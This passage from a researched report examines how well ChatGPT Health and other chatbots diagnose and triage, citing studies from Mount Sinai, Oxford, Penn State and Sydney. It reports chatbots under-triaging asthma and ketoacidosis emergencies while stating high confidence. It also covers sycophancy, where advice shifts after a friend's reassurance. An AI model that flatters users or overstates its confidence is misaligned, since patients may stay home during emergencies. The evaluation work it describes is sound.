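The study he cites for AI's skill at diagnosis also tested treatment decisions, and the model scored much higher than physicians. Brodeur and colleagues gave the model five cases with questions about the next steps in care. In the preprint, its median score was 86%. Physicians who had answered the same questions for an earlier study scored 34% with their usual resources and 41% with the help of GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. The published version reports 89% for the model and 34% for physicians with their usual resources.

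Those numbers probably exaggerate the difference. The blogger allenlimd pointed out in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* that the marking scheme awards points across 22 items and deducts none for unnecessary or wrong tests. If each item is worth one point, a doctor who writes down the eight most important steps gets 36%, while a model that lists 20 of the 22 items gets 91%, even if it also orders five tests the patient doesn't need. In a clinic, those extra tests cost money and can lead to further procedures.

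The claim that doctors weigh treatments better than AI is plausible but untested here, and the claim that AI weighs them better rests on five cases and a scoring scheme that favours long answers. Stanford-led research suggests that doctors and AI work well together. Cohen reported in *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* that doctors who used AI did as well as the chatbot on hard treatment decisions, and better than colleagues with conventional tools.

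### How OpenAI grades health answers

OpenAI also tests its models on the kind of conversation people have with ChatGPT. Its benchmark for this, HealthBench, came out in May 2025 and contains 5,000 conversations about health, some with patients and some with health workers. For each one, physicians wrote criteria for what the model's next reply should contain and what it should avoid. There were 262 of these physicians. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. A grading model decides whether the reply meets it, and the score for the conversation is

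points earned / total points available from the positive criteria

Take the man from earlier in this report, who has a burning pain in his chest after dinner. A physician might write the criterion "tells him to get emergency care now" and give it 10 points. A reply that advises him to see a doctor if the pain gets worse does not meet it and earns none of the 10, because there is no partial credit. Two further criteria might offer 5 points for naming warning signs such as sweating and 3 for explaining that reflux is also possible. A fourth might deduct 8 for telling him he can safely stay at home. (All four are invented.)

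A reply that sends him to hospital and mentions reflux but omits the warning signs scores 13 of 18 points, or 72%. A reply that covers reflux and the warning signs but tells him to stay at home scores 3 + 5 − 8 = 0.

A HealthBench score is not a rate of correct diagnoses, because a model can lose points for leaving out useful context even when its medical advice is right. When the test came out, OpenAI's o3 scored 60% and GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, scored 32%. The gap shows how much the choice of model matters, but OpenAI has since replaced both models, so these scores don't show how good ChatGPT Health is today.

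The physicians' criteria make HealthBench more relevant to consumers than a journal's puzzle cases. HealthBench also penalises bad advice, unlike the marking scheme for treatment decisions. But the earlier part of each conversation is fixed, so the test can't show whether a patient would have revealed a vital detail in reply to the model's question or followed its advice. OpenAI also designed the test and has an interest in its models doing well on it.

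### The error study reported in June

In June, the San Francisco television station KTVU and several other news outlets reported that AI gets about a quarter of health questions wrong (Weaver, 2026, *Here's how often AI ‘doctors’ get things wrong, according to human experts*). The figure comes from a Pennsylvania State University study, *Dr. GPT Will See You Now, but Should It?* (Mingole, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025), which analysed a week-long competition held in autumn 2024. Thirty-four students and staff put real or imaginary health questions to a chatbot of their choice and submitted 212 answers. Nine physicians divided the answers among themselves and rated them from 0 to 5.

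The physicians gave 76.2% of the answers at least a 3 for validity, which the researchers counted as accurate, and rated about a third as at least moderately harmful. Answers on neurology, dermatology and internal medicine did worst. In one internal medicine case, the chatbot presented one illness as the most likely when several were equally possible. The answer scored only 2 for validity, although it recommended seeing a physician.

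This is closer to everyday use than anything in Science because ordinary people wrote the questions. But it is a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT is wrong now. Two-thirds of the answers came from Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The best model, GPT-4o, gave only 26 answers, 22 of them accurate. With so few answers, its true accuracy rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 66% to 94%, and OpenAI has replaced the model several times since.

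The competition's rules may also have raised the error rate. The organisers offered $1,000 to the participant whose submissions were rated most harmful, as well as prizes for the best answers, so some participants may have looked for questions the chatbot would answer badly. That is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it doesn't measure how common they are. Only one physician rated each answer, so a strict or lenient grader could shift the results for a whole specialty.

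In its press release, *Calling Doctor GPT*, Penn State described the error rate as roughly double that of human physicians. But no physicians answered the 212 questions, so the study can't support that comparison. Microsoft's study tested doctors and AI on the same cases, and the doctors made more mistakes.

The researchers also had the chatbots look up passages from medical textbooks and guidelines before answering, but this didn't help much. A panel of seven doctors and medical students preferred Gemini's original answer in 136 of 140 cases. For the ChatGPT models, the panel had no clear preference between answers written with and without the lookup. At least in this setup, a lack of medical reference material was not the chatbots' main limitation.

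### From the research system to the consumer product

People can't use MAI-DxO on their phones, and ChatGPT Health doesn't include its panel of five doctors. But the standard MAI-DxO set-up made only a small difference in the preprint, where o3 solved 78.6% of the journal's cases alone and 81.9% with the set-up. In the Science version, most of the improvement also came from better underlying models, and the best results came with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, according to IT之家. Those results may not hold for GPT-5.5 Instant, the version that answered free ChatGPT users in July.

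The bigger difference is access to tests. Working alone, o3 ordered an average of $7,850 worth of care per case. Models that ordered little got only 30% to 50% of the cases right. ChatGPT Health can't order a biopsy and wait for the result. The Gatekeeper also supplied examination findings in clinical language on request, which a user at home can't do.

The studies also end once the AI has given a diagnosis or advice. A chatbot would probably say that a toddler with a fever and a sore ear has an ear infection. That may well be right on Monday, but the child could be much sicker by Wednesday. A family doctor can ask the parents to bring him back and see how he has changed. The parents could also return to the chatbot, but none of these studies followed anyone over several days to test whether the chatbot would recognise that its first answer no longer fitted.

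Even with a complete case, a person may not get the full benefit of the model's diagnostic ability. In a 2024 trial that Parsons helped to run, 50 physicians were given all the facts of complex cases and asked to diagnose them. Half used ChatGPT Plus and half used conventional resources. UVA Health's *Does AI Improve Doctors' Diagnoses?* (2024) reports that access to the chatbot made no significant difference. Brodeur and colleagues report that, on the same cases, the physicians scored 76% with it and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%.

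## What gets lost between the patient and the chatbot

Patients can still reach the wrong diagnosis with a language model that is good at diagnosing written cases, because they may leave out a key fact or pick the wrong item from a correct reply. ChatGPT barely helped the physicians in the UVA trial, and members of the public did worse in an experiment led by the University of Oxford. The models in that experiment named a relevant condition about 95% of the time on their own, but people who consulted them did so less than 35% of the time.

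### The Oxford experiment

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults short medical cases to work through as if the symptoms were their own. Three doctors wrote the ten cases, which ranged from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and revised each one until they agreed on the care it called for. Four other doctors then listed the conditions that could explain each case. Participants had to choose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name every condition they thought relevant. Their answer on conditions counted as correct if it included at least one from the doctors' list.

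The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, and most chose a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each group produced 600 answers. The team also gave the models the full cases directly, and checked how often each model mentioned a relevant condition in conversations with participants.

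| Named at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with the full case | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

On average, accuracy fell by about 26 percentage points between the full case and the conversation, and by at least another 34 between the conversation and the participant's answer.

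The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, though the control group still named one less than half the time. The chatbot users chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2% of cases, no better than the control group, while the models alone chose it in 56.3%.

This finding supports the doctors' warnings more directly than any test of a model's diagnostic skill, because many people who ask a chatbot would otherwise use a search engine. But the researchers collected the data in autumn 2024, using models that are now old. The cases also involved common conditions, which are easy to look up, and Bean and colleagues accept that rare conditions might give a different result.

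### What the patient notices and types

Information is first lost in the patient's opening message. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with only part of the information needed. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned further symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. Several people mainly asked narrow questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?", which left the model little room to suggest anything else. One person apparently withheld details on purpose to test whether the chatbot's suggestions fitted those details.

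The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, they focused their responses on a single term that was not central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia".

All these participants could copy from a written description of the symptoms. A real patient has to notice the symptoms and decide which to mention, so the loss could be larger outside the experiment. But a real patient also has more at stake than the £2.25 that participants received, and can answer follow-up questions that a short case doesn't cover.

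In *What's Up, Doc?*, Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025) examined 11,000 real health conversations between people and chatbots and found missing context and leading questions. Leading questions can encourage sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with what the user says or seems to want.

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the distance between a patient's vague or misframed worry and a problem that a clinician can work on. Doctors close this gap by taking a history, which can be very effective. In a classic outpatient study that the paper cites, doctors diagnosed 80 new patients after reading each one's referral letter and taking a history. For 66 of the patients, that diagnosis matched the one finally accepted.

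That is encouraging for chatbots, since a history consists of words. But in that study the doctors chose the questions, and another doctor had already summarised the problem in the letter. Lin, the family physician who found ChatGPT Health inadequate, argues that a chatbot has to ask about things patients may not realise are relevant, as well as process what it receives. OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant, the free model at launch, had become better at asking for context.

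### Chatbots that interview the patient

Google has tested how much it helps when a chatbot asks users about their symptoms. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) put an experimental symptom checker into the Fitbit app, where 13,917 people in the US completed at least one conversation about their own symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned them to five versions. One behaved like an ordinary chatbot and left users to decide what to mention. Two others covered the standard topics of a medical history, such as when the symptom began and what makes it worse. The last two chose their own questions.

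Some participants later reported a diagnosis from a health professional. The researchers counted the AI as correct if that diagnosis was among its first five suggestions. The four versions that drew out more information were on average about 28% more accurate than the ordinary one. Accuracy was 77.5% with the standard topics and 72.1% when the AI chose what to ask, a difference that could be due to chance.

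Breda and colleagues also had family physicians write their own lists from 517 of the transcripts. The AI's lists were more accurate, mainly when the physicians felt unsure of their answers. This is some evidence against the view, reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer in April, that chatbots struggle when information is scarce. However, the physicians could only read the AI's interviews and could not ask their own questions.

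The study doesn't settle whether the gap in the Oxford experiment has narrowed. It had no control group using a search engine, and it scored the AI's list rather than participants' conclusions, so it didn't measure the larger of the two Oxford losses. The ordinary version ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is also older than the models ChatGPT has used since July. Google's results do suggest that better questions can recover part of the first loss. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical tests, but doubted that this would necessarily help real users.

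### How a missing fact changes the diagnosis

A single omitted fact can matter a great deal because it may change the base rate for people like the patient. Suppose that 90% of people with a certain disease have a particular finding (its sensitivity), and that 95% of people without the disease don't have it (its specificity). The chance that someone with the finding has the disease is

(sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

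This is what it means for 1,000 people, at two different base rates:

| | 1% have the disease | 20% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Have the disease and the finding | 9 | 180 |
| Have the finding but not the disease | about 50 | 40 |
| Chance of disease, given the finding | 15% | 82% |

The finding is the same in both columns, but at the lower base rate most people who have it are healthy, because there are so many more healthy people to produce false alarms.

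The disease might be a blood clot in the lungs, with the lower rate applying to otherwise healthy young adults with chest pain and the higher rate to people with the same pain who have recently had major surgery. (The rates are invented, but surgery does raise the risk of clots.) A man who describes his chest pain in detail but doesn't mention his knee operation three weeks ago, perhaps because he doesn't see the connection, will seem to belong in the first column.

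A language model doesn't normally work through this formula, but it is more likely to bring up a clot if he mentions the operation. Other facts can change a base rate just as much. A fever is more likely to be malaria after a trip to a country with the disease, and bowel trouble is more likely to be cancer in someone whose mother and brother had bowel cancer.

### The pregnancy error

The journalist Amanda Caswell described a mistake of this kind in *ChatGPT Health told me I'm pregnant (I'm not)*, published by Tom's Guide on 24 July, the day after the rollout began. After she typed in her symptoms, the chatbot wrongly told her that she was pregnant. A vasectomy and her perimenopause, the years of hormonal change before periods stop, made pregnancy extremely unlikely.

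The symptoms themselves appear to have misled the chatbot. Perimenopause and early pregnancy can both cause missed periods, tiredness and changes in mood. These symptoms alone make pregnancy a possibility for a woman who could conceive, but the chatbot wrongly treated it as a conclusion. A doctor would ask about contraception or suggest a test before going further.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the two facts matter. If the symptoms are ten times as common in pregnant women as in other women, and one in ten women like the patient is pregnant, the symptoms raise her chance of being pregnant to about 53%. If only one in 1,000 is pregnant, they raise it to about 1%. The patient's message could be the same in both cases, but "you're pregnant" would be a reasonable guess in the first and a very poor one in the second.

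Caswell's conversation took place the week before her article came out, and so before the general rollout. That makes it weak evidence about the product most people now use. Connected records might not have prevented the error anyway, because ChatGPT Health is for the user's own records and a vasectomy is in the man's. Perimenopause would appear in her records only if she had discussed it with a doctor who wrote it down.

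### What the connected record contains

ChatGPT has no record of visits to providers it doesn't support unless the user describes them or uploads the documents. Users can ask OpenAI to add a missing provider. Access to a connected account can also expire, and new results don't arrive until the user reconnects it.

The woman from earlier, who is always tired and short of breath, stopped taking a beta blocker in spring. If her medication list still includes this heart drug, which often causes tiredness, ChatGPT may attribute her symptoms to it and give less weight to a lack of iron. If she also buys ibuprofen at the supermarket for her back, it may not be in any record because no doctor prescribed it. Ibuprofen can make the stomach bleed, which would explain low iron, but ChatGPT could miss this cause if it doesn't know she takes the drug.

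A user checking her medication list can spot a drug she no longer takes more easily than one that was never listed, because nothing on the screen indicates that it is missing. OpenAI advises users to add missing information and check important details against the original source. To do that, they need to know what is relevant, which is the same difficulty they had when typing the question.

Parents face a further problem because OpenAI intends the connected feature for the user's own records. If a father asks about his daughter's cough from his own account, the answer won't draw on her medical history. Unless he makes clear that she is the one who is ill, his own asthma might influence the answer. OpenAI recommends a separate account or project for someone else's information.

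### What a watch measures badly

A smartwatch adds a lot of data, but much of it is estimated. In January, Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at the Washington Post, connected ten years of Apple Watch data to ChatGPT Health. The data covered 29 million steps and 6 million heartbeats, according to MedCity News' *WaPo Columnist and CMS Official Provide Dueling Narratives of ChatGPT Health* (2026). He asked the chatbot to grade his heart health from A to F, and it gave him an F. The grade rose only to a D after he connected his medical records, and much of the assessment was based on a single measurement from the watch, as he explained in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data* (2026), a reprint of his column.

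Fowler showed the results to the cardiologist Eric Topol, who called the assessment "baseless", according to iDrop News' *The Perils of Handing Your Health Data to ChatGPT*. The article notes that some of the errors came from poor inputs and were not entirely the chatbot's fault.

A large amount of data, such as six million heartbeats, cancels out only random errors. If a watch consistently underestimates someone's fitness, ten years of readings will give the same wrong answer as one year. The watch has to infer fitness from pulse and movement, whereas a laboratory measures how much oxygen a person uses while running on a treadmill with a mask on.

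Watches are more useful for showing recent changes from the wearer's own normal. Breda and colleagues found that heart rate and sleep shifted in the days before people reported symptoms that the symptom checker identified as a respiratory infection. A question such as "has my resting pulse gone up this week?" therefore suits the data better than Fowler's request for an overall grade. For that question, it also matters less if the watch always reads a little low.

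For users of other devices, the numbers ChatGPT has may differ from those on their own screen. OpenAI warns that some scores, such as sleep scores, may not transfer through Apple Health or may be calculated differently.

### What only an examination shows

When a toddler has a fever and a sore ear, the doctor looks at the eardrum, which the parents cannot see. A doctor may also notice what a patient hasn't thought to report, such as slightly yellow eyes or breathlessness after the walk from the waiting room.

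In the outpatient study, the letter and the history led to the accepted diagnosis in 66 patients but not in the other 14, or about one in six. Breda and colleagues also acknowledge that confirming many illnesses requires an examination or laboratory tests. A user can supply some of the missing information, such as a photograph of a rash or a reading from a home blood pressure monitor, but even a better language model can't detect a heart murmur that nobody has listened for.

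The danger is that a chatbot's reply can read just as smoothly when a finding is missing. Mayo Clinic's *Thinking about AI to diagnose symptoms?* warns that an AI tool probably won't have all the details it needs for a diagnosis, so it "may confidently mislead you."

### What the patient takes from the reply

The larger loss in the Oxford experiment came after the models answered. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants then listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. About 34% of their choices would have been correct if they had picked at random from the chatbot's suggestions, so their own judgement added very little.

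Ranking a list of possible conditions takes medical knowledge, and people who lacked it were relying on the chatbot to supply it. When the researchers asked participants to justify their choices, one wrote that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* quotes Adam Mahdi, who runs the Oxford lab behind the study: "AI has the medical knowledge, but people struggle to get useful advice from it."

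Users can limit the damage by checking what they read, but many don't. *ChatGPT missing gynaecological cancers when asked about ‘red-flag’ symptoms*, from the British cancer charity The Eve Appeal, describes the charity's survey of women who had experienced gynaecological problems. Among those who had asked an AI chatbot about them, fewer than one in four had clicked on its source links, and 24% had felt reassured that they didn't need to worry. The survey can't show how many of them were right. Only 27% had told ChatGPT that they were in the UK. Leaving this out may matter, because in the Oxford experiment a model recommended a partial American phone number and the Australian emergency line in the same conversation.

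Tests that leave out real people miss these problems. Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with a language model playing the patient, and these simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. Their scores on individual cases were unrelated to those of the human participants. Scores on medical exam questions were also a poor guide to how people performed. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on questions about the condition while people using it scored below 20%.

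In the Penn State study, physicians rated about 76% of chatbot answers accurate, but they judged each answer against the question as typed. They could not tell what the person asking had left out, and the study did not measure what that person concluded from the reply.

### Which gaps connected records can close

Unlike the chatbots in the Oxford experiment, ChatGPT Health can look up a user's history. This should help most with facts that a doctor has recorded but the patient has forgotten or doesn't think relevant. If the man with chest pain had his knee operation at a connected hospital, the record can put him in the right column of the table even if he never mentions the operation.

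Fortune reported an example that Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's CEO of applications, gave at the January launch. While she was in hospital with a kidney stone, she developed an infection, and a resident prescribed a standard antibiotic. Simo checked the drug against the medical history she had stored in ChatGPT. An executive's story at a product launch is hardly neutral evidence. Still, the task suits the tool because the drug has a name, the history is in writing, and the patient can discuss the result with a doctor before taking anything.

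People with long and complicated histories may benefit most. MedCity News contrasts Fowler's experience of the tool's accuracy with the opposite experience of a young woman with a rare disease, whose mother, Amy Gleason, works for the US agency that runs Medicare. The difference is plausible, because a rare disease in the record changes how likely many complications are, whereas Fowler's records barely changed an assessment that depended on his watch. But these are only two people, and they may differ in many other ways.

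Medical records cannot show a symptom that began this morning, the findings of an examination nobody has done, or a medicine bought without a prescription. The user can type in some of this, and ChatGPT may remember it for later conversations if memory is on. Records also do little to help the user decide which of ChatGPT's suggestions to believe.

The Oxford figures allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, but at most 34.5% of participants' answers included one, so about half of the correct suggestions appeared in their answers. If perfect records had raised the 69% to the 95% that the models achieved with the full case, and participants had still used half of the correct suggestions, they would have named a relevant condition about 48% of the time, roughly as often as the control group did without a chatbot.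 The estimate assumes that better information would not also make the replies easier to use. It might, because a model with the full history could offer fewer wrong suggestions. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the experiment with current models and give half of the participants connected records.

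## Missed emergencies and false alarms

A wrong diagnosis may do little harm if the patient still goes to hospital, where doctors can correct it. Bad advice about urgency is harder to correct because the patient may stay at home. In the first independent safety test of ChatGPT Health, the chatbot recommended waiting a day or two in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies, and it recommended unnecessary appointments in most responses to minor complaints. Later research found that the share of missed emergencies depends heavily on the answer format testers ask for.

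### Why urgency can matter more than the name of the disease

Suppose a man with burning chest pain after dinner has a 90% chance of reflux and a 5% chance of a heart attack (the numbers are invented). A chatbot that names reflux will be right nine times out of ten. But if it tells every such man to stay at home, one in 20 will have an untreated heart attack.

The right advice depends on the chance of an emergency and on how bad each mistake would be. If *p* is the chance of an emergency, *M* the harm of missing one and *N* the harm of a needless trip to hospital, then going is the better choice when

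p × M > (1 − p) × N, or p > N / (N + M)

If missing a heart attack is 99 times as bad as a needless trip, the man should go whenever his risk is above 1%. People will disagree about the 99, but if his risk is 5%, he should go as long as a missed heart attack is more than 19 times as bad.

Under-triage delays treatment, and some conditions become deadly within hours. Over-triage worries patients, wastes their time and money, and may take an appointment that someone else needed. Each false alarm does less harm than a missed emergency, but false alarms can be far more common. If ten people in 1,000 have an emergency, a cautious chatbot might send all ten to hospital along with 200 of the others. Fewer than 5% of the people sent would need to be there, and people who had been through several false alarms might start to ignore the advice. A useful test has to count both errors, because a chatbot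 that sent everyone to hospital would never miss an emergency.

### The Mount Sinai test

Researchers at Mount Sinai, a hospital system in New York, tested ChatGPT Health from 9 to 11 January 2026, just after OpenAI announced it. They published the results in Nature Medicine on 23 February as *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026). For the test, they wrote 30 scenarios from 21 areas of medicine, each in two versions, for a total of 60 vignettes. One version gave only symptoms and history, while the other added findings such as blood tests, pulse and oxygen levels.

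The researchers then varied four details in each vignette: the patient's race (Black or white), the patient's sex, whether the patient repeated someone's mistaken opinion of the symptoms, such as "My friend said it's nothing serious", and whether the patient had trouble getting care, for example because of poor insurance or a lack of transport. This gave 16 variants of each vignette and 960 responses in all. The researchers asked each question only once, in a new conversation.

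ChatGPT Health had to explain its reasoning, state its confidence and choose one of four levels of care. Three physicians, all of them authors of the paper, independently set the correct levels using guidelines from 58 professional bodies. Their agreement was high, at 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect. For half the vignettes they accepted only one level, and for the other half either of two neighbouring levels. These are the results for the vignettes with a single correct level:

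| Correct level of care | Responses | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| A: monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% |
| B: see a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% |
| C: see a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% |
| D: go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% |

The chatbot did well on cases of moderate severity but badly on very mild and very severe ones. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that it tended towards middle ratings because cases at the extremes are rare in its training data. One of the journal's reviewers offered a similar explanation in the published *Peer Review File* and called the study's design and analysis rigorous. Isaac Kohane, who works on medical computing at Harvard, said in TechTarget's *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy* that language models are "least safe at the clinical extremes".

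Results were less alarming for the vignettes with two acceptable levels, where only three of 480 responses were less urgent than the physicians considered safe. But when both C and D were acceptable, ChatGPT Health chose C, the slower option, 72.7% of the time.

### Which emergencies it missed

The four emergency vignettes covered only two illnesses. One was a severe asthma attack in a 36-year-old man who had used his inhaler four times without relief. The other was diabetic ketoacidosis in a 23-year-old man with type 1 diabetes. In this condition, a lack of insulin makes the body burn fat too fast and turns the blood acidic. From the figures that Ramaswamy and colleagues report, the misses divide up like this:

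| Under-triaged responses | With test results | Symptoms only |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

The chatbot often identified the warning sign but played it down. One asthma response described the man's slightly raised carbon dioxide as an early sign that he was not ventilating well, but added that the findings "don't prove immediate respiratory failure". People having an asthma attack usually breathe fast, which lowers their carbon dioxide, so a raised level can mean they are tiring. In the diabetes case, the chatbot identified "early" or "mild" ketoacidosis but sometimes recommended care outside hospital, as if the man only had high blood sugar.

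ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses to four textbook emergencies that the researchers tested separately: stroke, meningitis, a severe allergic reaction and a tear in the body's main artery. Adding these to the original 64 responses would lower the share of missed emergencies from 52% to 17%. Both figures depend on which illnesses the researchers included, so neither is the rate for emergencies in general. The results suggest that ChatGPT Health mainly misses emergencies in illnesses that look manageable at first and become dangerous as they develop.

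The test also left open whether race affects the advice. Across the vignettes with one correct triage level, the under-triage rate was 17.0% for Black patients and 14.3% for white patients, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the ketoacidosis vignette with test results, the chatbot under-triaged four of eight Black patients and one of eight white patients, too few cases to establish a bias or rule one out.

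### False alarms and the effect of test results

ChatGPT Health over-triaged minor complaints in 83 of the 128 responses. Most of these 83 recommended a routine appointment, which was one level too high, and none sent the patient to an emergency department. If people followed this advice, the extra load would fall mainly on doctors' offices and clinics.

Test results prevented many of the false alarms. The chatbot over-triaged minor complaints 95.3% of the time when it had only symptoms and 34.4% of the time when it also had findings. In one vignette, a 24-year-old man had a sore throat and a slight fever but could eat and drink normally. When the vignette included a negative strep test, the chatbot told him to stay at home in all 16 responses. Without the test, it told him in 13 of 16 responses to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, often because he might have strep. This caution was understandable,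 but the physicians had decided that he could stay at home with or without the test result.

Few people with a new sore throat have a strep result, even if they have connected their records, so the higher rate is probably closer to what users experience. In the emergencies, test results didn't reduce under-triage, which was 56.2% with them and 46.9% without. That difference could be due to chance.

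### When a friend plays the symptoms down

A friend's or relative's opinion made a difference only in cases where the physicians had accepted two levels of care. In those cases, the recommendation shifted in eight of 240 responses without such an opinion and in 32 of 240 with one, a fourfold increase. The paper's headline figure, an odds ratio of 11.7, looks larger because it comes from a statistical model that accounts for repeated versions of the same case. That estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of 3.7 to 36.6.

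Of the 40 shifts, 21 were towards less urgent care. Thirty of the 32 recommendations that shifted after a comment were still within the range the physicians accepted, and the comments had no significant effect in the vignettes with one correct level. So a relative's reassurance didn't usually lead to dangerous advice in this test, but it did influence an answer that should have depended on the symptoms. Users who want an independent opinion may do better to leave out what their relatives think.

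### Crisis messages for suicidal users

When ChatGPT detects a risk of suicide, it can display a banner that says help is available and links to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, the US helpline. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this banner with seven scenarios about suicidal thoughts. They wrote two versions of each, making 14 vignettes, and tested each vignette in 16 variants. The banner appeared for only four vignettes and was absent from all 160 responses to the other ten.

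In one scenario, a 27-year-old man seeking help said he had thought about an overdose. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the vignette gave only his symptoms, and in none when it added normal blood test results, which don't show whether he is safe. The banner also appeared less reliably when patients had thought of a method than when they had not, although having thought of a method generally means a higher risk.

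In both versions of this man's case, the chatbot advised him to see someone within 24 to 48 hours. But when the banner was missing, he had no direct way to reach someone he could talk to that night.

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) describes a broader test of mental health emergencies. The chatbots had to rate their confidence in each recommendation, and 95.6% of the 1,665 available ratings were high, including those in all 23 cases in which a chatbot under-triaged an emergency. Users therefore can't rely on a chatbot's stated confidence to tell a safe recommendation from a dangerous one.

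### Did the format of the test cause the failures?

When Healthcare Brew (2026) reported the results, it pointed to OpenAI's usual disclaimer about diagnosis and treatment, but that does not really address a finding about triage. Ramaswamy and colleagues quote OpenAI's January announcement, which listed how urgently to encourage a follow-up with a clinician among the things the AI should get right. They argue that consumer health AI might need safety checks before release, as medical devices do. They don't oppose such tools in principle. Senior author Girish Nadkarni told Healthcare Brew that "the need for these tools is real" because access to care is limited.

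Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), researchers at Macquarie University in Sydney, raised a more serious objection in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They pointed out that the Mount Sinai prompt was more like an exam than a conversation. It required a single-letter answer, even if the chatbot would normally have asked a question first, and allowed it to use only the information in the message. In ordinary use, a chatbot can give advice that a single letter can't express, such as telling someone to see a doctor today and to go straight to hospital if their breathing gets worse.

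The Sydney team first wrote its own asthma case and gave it to each of five models 25 times as a multiple-choice question and 25 times as an open-ended one. GPT-5.2 sent the patient to the emergency department four times in the multiple-choice format and all 25 times in the open-ended one. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro went from none to 25. Two of Anthropic's Claude models were right all 25 times in both formats. In an early version of the paper, the team concluded that the format, not the models' ability, caused the failures.

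The researchers had to retreat from that conclusion after a closer replication. They gave the Mount Sinai team's own 60 vignettes to six models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4. They used the original prompt, the original wording without the restrictions, and a version rewritten as a patient might put it, which the models answered either with a letter or freely. For the four emergency vignettes, the results were:

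| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with all restrictions | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 35.4% |
| Rewritten in a patient's words | Letter | 20.8% |
| Rewritten in a patient's words | Free text | 50.0% |

This time, the letter made the models look safer, partly because of the scoring. Two language models converted each free-text answer into one of the four levels, counting only the main recommendation. For the rewritten emergencies, every answer they marked as a miss got a C, which stands for care within 24 to 48 hours. But many of these answers told the patient to be seen the same day, and the scale has no level for that. A typical reply to the man with ketoacidosis advised him to check his blood sugar and ketones immediately, and to go to the emergency department if they were high or he couldn't check them.

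Whether that reply is safe depends on the patient. Someone who has a meter and follows the instructions will probably reach hospital in time, but someone who remembers only "get seen today" might spend the afternoon trying to reach a doctor's office. A physician on the Sydney team considered two of these answers safe, but reviewed only those two.

The same physician didn't agree that the asthma case had to be an emergency, because the man could still speak in full sentences. Ramaswamy and colleagues hold that no experienced clinician would delay care in such cases. Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 missed emergencies, and leaving it out would reduce the share missed to five of 32, or 16%.

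The replication doesn't show that ChatGPT Health reliably catches emergencies, however, because the team reached the models through OpenAI's interface for developers and did not test the consumer product or its crisis banner. It also used only the baseline variant of each vignette, in which the patient is a white man with no comment from a friend and no trouble getting care. Fraile Navarro and colleagues note that ChatGPT Health itself missed just one of the four emergencies in this variant, or 25%, and treat that as the fair comparison. But that figure makes the product look better than it should, because in the asthma case without test results, ChatGPT Health chose the emergency department in only one of the 16 variants, which happened to be the baseline.

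The format clearly affects the measured rate but can't fully explain it, because most answers to the asthma case without test results recommended less urgent care than the emergency department in every format of the replication. The effect of the ban on questions is still unclear. About 37% of the free-text answers asked the patient a question, and 60% made the advice depend on something the patient would have to check or report. But each test ended after the first reply, so nobody found out whether the patient's answer would have changed the recommendation.

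### Tests of newer models and longer conversations

The Mount Sinai team tested ChatGPT Health when it ran on GPT-5 mini, a small model, with reasoning switched on. The replication used newer models, but ChatGPT's standard models since July have been newer still. So neither study measures how often the current version of ChatGPT Health misses an emergency.

Changing the model behind ChatGPT can make a large difference to the safety of its advice. *Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy of Ada Health and WebMD* used data from 37 emergency patients to compare the tools' advice with that of independent physicians. ChatGPT gave unsafe advice for 15 patients when it ran on GPT-3.5 and for eight when it ran on GPT-4. Two conventional symptom checkers, which ask users set questions, gave unsafe advice for five patients (Ada) and seven (WebMD). With so few patients, GPT-4's result could not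 be distinguished from theirs. The improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 makes OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.5 Instant is better at triage plausible, but the claim would need an independent test.

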